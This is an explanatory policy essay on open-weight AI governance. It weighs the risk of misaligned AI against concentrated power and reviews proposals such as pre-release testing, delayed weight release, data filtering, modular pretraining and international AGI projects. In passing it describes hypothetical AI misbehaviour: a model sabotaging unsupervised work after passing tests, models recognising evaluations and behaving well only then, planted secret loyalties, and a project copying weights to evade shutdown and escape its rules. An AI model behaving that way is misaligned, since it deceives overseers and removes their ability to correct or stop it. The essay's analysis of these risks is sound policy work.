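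Misuse is a weaker argument for having fewer developers, because several companies could all keep their models closed and monitor their customers. Asking people about different kinds of developer could therefore help separate their motives. The table shows what a person with only one of these motives would probably support.

| Motive | Powerful open model from the United States | Powerful open model from China | New closed developer in the United States |
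|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of misaligned AI | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Fear of misuse | Restrict | Restrict | Allow, with safeguards |
| Competition with China | Allow | Restrict | Allow |
| Profits of an existing closed developer | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Fear of corporate power | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Distrust of government | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Competition with China is the easiest motive to recognize, because it should make people treat Chinese and American models differently. This motive fits the officials who considered banning Chinese models in July 2026 better than fear of misaligned AI does. But people may also want to restrict Chinese models because they fear secret loyalties or censorship, so singling out those models doesn't prove that someone wants to beat China.

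A closed developer that fears misaligned AI and one that wants to protect its profits could ask for the same restrictions. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, raises this problem in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in restricting competitors. They spend huge sums on models, and cheaper open models could take their customers while they seek new investors. He therefore warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

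Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of American calls for a slower pace was "very suspicious" when Chinese open models were undercutting American prices. She still thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as "commercial anxiety".

A company's safety argument is weaker evidence of what the company fears when it has a conflict of interest, though the argument may still be right. Support for a rule that burdened the company more than its rivals would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing is only partial evidence of this kind, because open developers might find the tests harder to pass. Commercial interest doesn't easily explain why MIRI, which sells no models, wants to stop frontier development.

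Distrust of government can lead people to support open models, just as fear of corporate power can. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater danger at present is the effect of government restrictions on innovation and liberty. It values open models partly because they could prevent a top-down approach that lets a government interfere with people's access to information or services. It accepts that using Chinese models in some infrastructure may deserve scrutiny, but doesn't want such concerns to count against open models in general.

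People's views on regulating large companies can distinguish these motives. Von Thun, who worries about corporate power, considers the EU's AI Act better than letting companies define safety. Economic Security California Action likewise supported SB 1047 because it wanted to hold large technology companies accountable. Someone who mainly distrusts the government would have more reason to oppose such rules, even if they also disliked the companies.

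*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine how perceived risk, trust in the government and trust in AI companies may separately influence support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. A similar study of open weights could compare people who trust the government equally but fear different risks, to show how much their main fear affects the policy they support.

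## Which policies could reduce both risks?

People who rank the two risks differently could still support the same policy if it reduced both. Most such proposals either set conditions for releasing models or change who builds them. Several of the release proposals were designed mainly to prevent misuse, so they may do little about misaligned AI or concentrated power.

### Testing, delay and outside access

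CFG recommends a tiered system that requires developers to provide credible evidence of safety before they publish an advanced model's weights. This evidence could be a "safety case", a set of precise claims about the model supported by tests and argument. No common standard exists, so one company can withhold a model as dangerous while another publishes a similar one. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. CFG notes that an updated, open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general capability tests. This suggests that one company's caution achieves little if others don't share it, although the tests did not measure the danger Anthropic had in mind and so don't show that R1 was dangerous.

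CFG wants government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, to work out the thresholds, though it concedes that these bodies have different priorities. An essay in Tech Policy Press urges Congress to require risk assessments for both open and closed models. Like Amodei's testing plan, such rules would probably work better against misuse than misalignment, because a capable model may recognize a test and behave well. They could also concentrate power if officials used them to favor particular companies.

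A developer could also delay publishing a model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab has proposed widening access in stages, from a monitored API to fully open weights, as the evidence allows (SmarterX). A delay gives people time to notice misaligned behavior that the tests missed. In the earlier example, a model passed its tests in March but was found in September to sabotage unsupervised work. If the developer had waited until October to publish the weights, it could still have switched the model off. But a delay of a few months would not reveal abilities that better fine-tuning brings out years later.

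A delay also gives people with access to closed models an advantage. If task length keeps doubling every four months, a six-month delay leaves the public with a model that can handle tasks only about a third as long. That ratio would at least stay constant, while a fixed limit on what developers may publish would let the gap keep growing. But the delay protects nobody if other developers don't wait. Chinese open models are about four months behind the frontier, so a comparable model would be available before the delayed American one came out.

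Giving vetted researchers access to unpublished weights could reduce both risks, but only if the company can't refuse access to its critics. *Position* (2025) instead proposes requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" models that the public could study in place of the large ones. Small models were enough for the work on emergent misalignment, but an analog would not reveal a secret loyalty planted only in the large model.

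### Antitrust protection in return for open models

American frontier companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats, such as Chinese distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection on the condition that they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after an independent evaluation of each model's risks. American companies now publish weights when they choose, so start-ups can't plan around the next release. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

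The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would suit this plan, because they would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. Chinese models are so close behind that an American company could not wait long before publishing, but a model no stronger than the Chinese ones would pose little marginal risk.

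The trade could reduce the risk of misaligned AI if it helped companies share safety findings instead of racing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that cooperation between companies could prevent a race to the bottom. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. The scheduled releases would also give customers more alternatives, though the companies would keep exclusive access to their best systems.

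Antitrust officials doubt that the companies need special protection. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. If he is right, the companies would gain little from the protection, so they might refuse to publish weights in exchange for it.

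Antitrust protection would matter more to companies that wanted to slow down together. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A joint slowdown is also the kind of cooperation most likely to alarm people who fear concentrated power. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for safety work, but lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have questioned whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

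### Can a developer remove dangerous knowledge?

If a model never learned how to make a weapon, removing its safeguards would not reveal how. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology.

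The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list generated by another AI model. A small classifier then determined which of those documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, about 8% of the main training data.

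O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions on related biology, because testing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones scored about as well as chance. On subjects outside biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas attackers can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred.

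This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive publication, but it has serious limits:

- The attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a determined attacker could train for much longer. The relevant data may be harder to get. The documents and test questions for this research had cost more than $200,000 to produce.
- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of them, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but none survived fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.
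- The models were small and weak by the standards of 2025, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory.

Filtering training data mainly addresses misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or adherence to a set of principles. A model's goals are more like tendencies than facts, so a filtered model could be as misaligned as any other. Filtering might only make it less able to design a virus if it tried to take over.

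A frontier developer that wanted to sell knowledge of sensitive subjects, such as virology, to trusted laboratories but keep it from everyone else would normally have to train two models, which is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method that researchers at AE Studio developed with Anthropic. They add small removable modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. The developer can then delete the virology module before publishing the weights.

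In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data, and the method needed one training run instead of five. It did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. On the removed subjects, the modular model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while the filtered model did as well as one that had completed 85%.

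Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in the attack on the filtered models. They tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and don't know how later stages of training would affect the separation. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate, such as finding software flaws to fix them and finding them to exploit them. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary. It says it hasn't used the method in any production model and may never do so.

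Modular training also mainly addresses misuse, and it could make access less equal. The four modules allow 16 combinations, and the developer would decide who got which. Withholding the virology module would matter little, since an opposition party doesn't need to know how to modify a virus to resist a coup. Withholding the cybersecurity module could leave the party's computers less secure than the government's, and withholding a political strategy module, if one were built, would be even worse.

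### A project that may only train

One proposal would let only one Western project do pre-training, the long first stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. More than five competing companies would then fine-tune its models and sell them. The project could not sell anything itself, charge monopoly prices or use AI for lobbying. With no Western rival, it would have less reason to neglect safety, though it might still race against China.

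The companies would compete for customers but depend on the project for every new model. A secret loyalty planted during pre-training could reach all of the companies' products. The project could also do the extra training needed to make AI systems that carry out AI research, and it would have exclusive access to them. Davidson expects that such systems could give a small group an overwhelming lead. A government would presumably enforce the restrictions, and its leaders might prefer to use the project's power themselves.

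### How an international project would vote

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that governments share control of a single AGI project. The project would borrow its structure from Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization created to run communications satellites. The United States would found the project with eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and invite other countries to join, including China. Members would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. The resulting monopoly would let the project slow down or pause when AI began improving quickly.

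The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would depend on shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as publishing a model's weights or choosing which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass them.

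A summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves this out. The last 23% of shares would be sold in stages, and companies that bought them would get no votes. If unsold and nonvoting shares didn't count, the United States could start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Without the founders' requirement, that would be enough to make major decisions alone.

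The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder could shut down the data centers, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept the shared shutdown switches. It suggests instead that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Forethought calls the plan a work in progress. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment, and partly because AI research may speed up less than he expected. In either case, a monopoly would have smaller benefits to weigh against the power it concentrates.

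### Bostrom's open investment model

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them. Foreign shareholders would receive some of the profits and have a say in decisions, so their governments would have less reason to race or sabotage the project. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects.

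Bostrom argues that even unequal share ownership might spread influence more widely than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. On a scale where 0 means complete equality and values near 1 mean that very few people own everything, he puts inequality at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership and 0.96 for a national project.

That comparison could overstate how widely people would share control. Bostrom suggests that some shares might carry 1,000 votes each and others one, though he says the numbers are illustrative. If the founders held 1% of the shares with 1,000 votes each and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

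Open investment does little by itself to make AI systems safer and relies on the host government to test models and stop dangerous development. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. Open investment is easy to start because investors can already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet and Meta, although a few people hold controlling stakes in both.

### What if a project stops obeying its rules?

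All three plans depend on rules that the builders of advanced AI might one day be able to ignore. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. The project's board decides which rules the AI follows and can change them. If AI then improves very quickly, the project might be able to raise its own army, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival system. It would then be a world government and would share power only if it chose to. Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast and how far AI improves.

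Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach that position, because its government could take it over first. A government project would face weaker limits, mainly threats from other countries. A coalition would face the weakest outside limits, since it could include every country that makes essential chip equipment, so its members would have to restrain one another. Forethought's argument raises a problem for Bostrom's plan, because a promise never to nationalize the company would remove one of the strongest checks on it.

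The draft treaty would lapse five years after the project built AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner, but a project that no longer feared its members could ignore the date. Shutdown switches could fail if the project had secretly copied its model to other computers. Splitting the weights makes theft harder, but the project must recombine them whenever it runs the model.

The AI could be a stronger safeguard if it refused to help anyone break the rules. The draft treaty is meant to prevent the AI from being loyal to a single person or country. This would work only if the AI were aligned and free of secret loyalties, and no single leader could retrain it. People who fear misaligned AI and people who fear a coup would therefore need many of the same safeguards.

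No safeguard is sure to work after a project gains decisive power, so preventing anyone from gaining it is safer. This is a reason to keep several developers at similar levels of capability or to slow all of them down. Someone who fears misaligned AI might accept the slowdown but object to having several developers.

### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Some measures would help regardless of how many developers there are. Whistleblower protections, for example, could help employees report that their company had hidden an alarming test result, or that its chief executive was using a model without safeguards. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but it might not protect someone who reports that a model has a secret loyalty, unless the law counts that as a catastrophic risk.

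Whistleblowing also becomes less reliable as AI replaces employees, since fewer people could notice a plot. A centralized project would need special rules for whistleblowers, because it would probably keep much of its work secret, as MAGIC would. The law could let employees report safely to officials in several countries, so that no single government could suppress a complaint.

Independent evaluators working inside companies could do some of what whistleblowers do without requiring an employee to take a risk. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed giving organizations such as METR continuous access to a company's systems, training and safety practices, much like the access employees have, Holland & Knight reports. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. These pledges are weaker than a law because a company can withdraw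 them if the evaluators find something embarrassing.

Evaluators with that much access could also examine the models a company uses only internally. Amodei presents the idea mainly as protection against unsafe AI. To also guard against a coup, the evaluators would have to check who could use the strongest models and whether anyone had altered the training data. They would also need protection from dismissal and the right to publish serious findings.

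### Is the choice between the two risks false?

Asawa and Gonzalez call the choice between unsafe AI and consolidated power a false dichotomy. They want new nonprofit research institutions that would work at the frontier of AI, train independent experts and advise governments. They argue that policymakers depend on AI companies for expertise, and that these companies decide what outside evaluators may see and publish. They compare AI with medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators and outside researchers help decide whether the drugs are safe.

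Asawa and Gonzalez also compare AI with nuclear weapons. The public did not need to know how to build a bomb, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to challenge government policy. Asawa and Gonzalez think the situation with AI is worse because few people outside AI companies understand how the strongest models work.

Asawa and Gonzalez want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund these institutions. They acknowledge that some frontier companies began with similar aims, then took private investment because research was expensive. They hope permanent funding would keep the new institutions from doing the same. The funding would also have to come without conditions, or the institutions might avoid criticizing their funders.

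Asawa and Gonzalez are right about oversight, because giving independent experts access to a closed model doesn't put it in the hands of criminals or add another frontier developer. They are less convincing about the number of developers, because a merger that reduced racing would still remove rivals. Some choices about release are also hard to avoid. If a model could design a weapon that nobody can defend against, someone would have to decide who, if anyone, may use the model.

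The table compares each proposal with the situation in 2026, when several companies led the field and some developers published weights. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements and assume that the rules are enforced.

| Proposal | Risk from misaligned AI | Risk from concentrated power | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before publication | Slightly lower | Could go either way | Governments |
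| Delayed publication of weights | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Developers, unless a law required it |
| Access for vetted outsiders | Lower | Lower, if companies can't choose them | An independent body |
| Antitrust protection for scheduled open releases | Could go either way | Could go either way | Antitrust authorities |
| Filtering training data | Little change | Little change | Developers |
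| Modular training | Little change | Slightly higher | Developers |
| Single pre-training project | Slightly lower | Higher | The host government |
| Forethought's international project | Lower | Higher, but less so than with one country in charge | Member governments |
| Bostrom's model with several companies | Little change | Slightly lower | Courts, shareholders and the host government |
| Whistleblower protection | Lower | Lower | Courts and regulators |
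| Embedded evaluators | Lower | Lower, if they are independent | Companies, unless a law required it |
| Asawa and Gonzalez's research institutions | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Their funders and governing boards |
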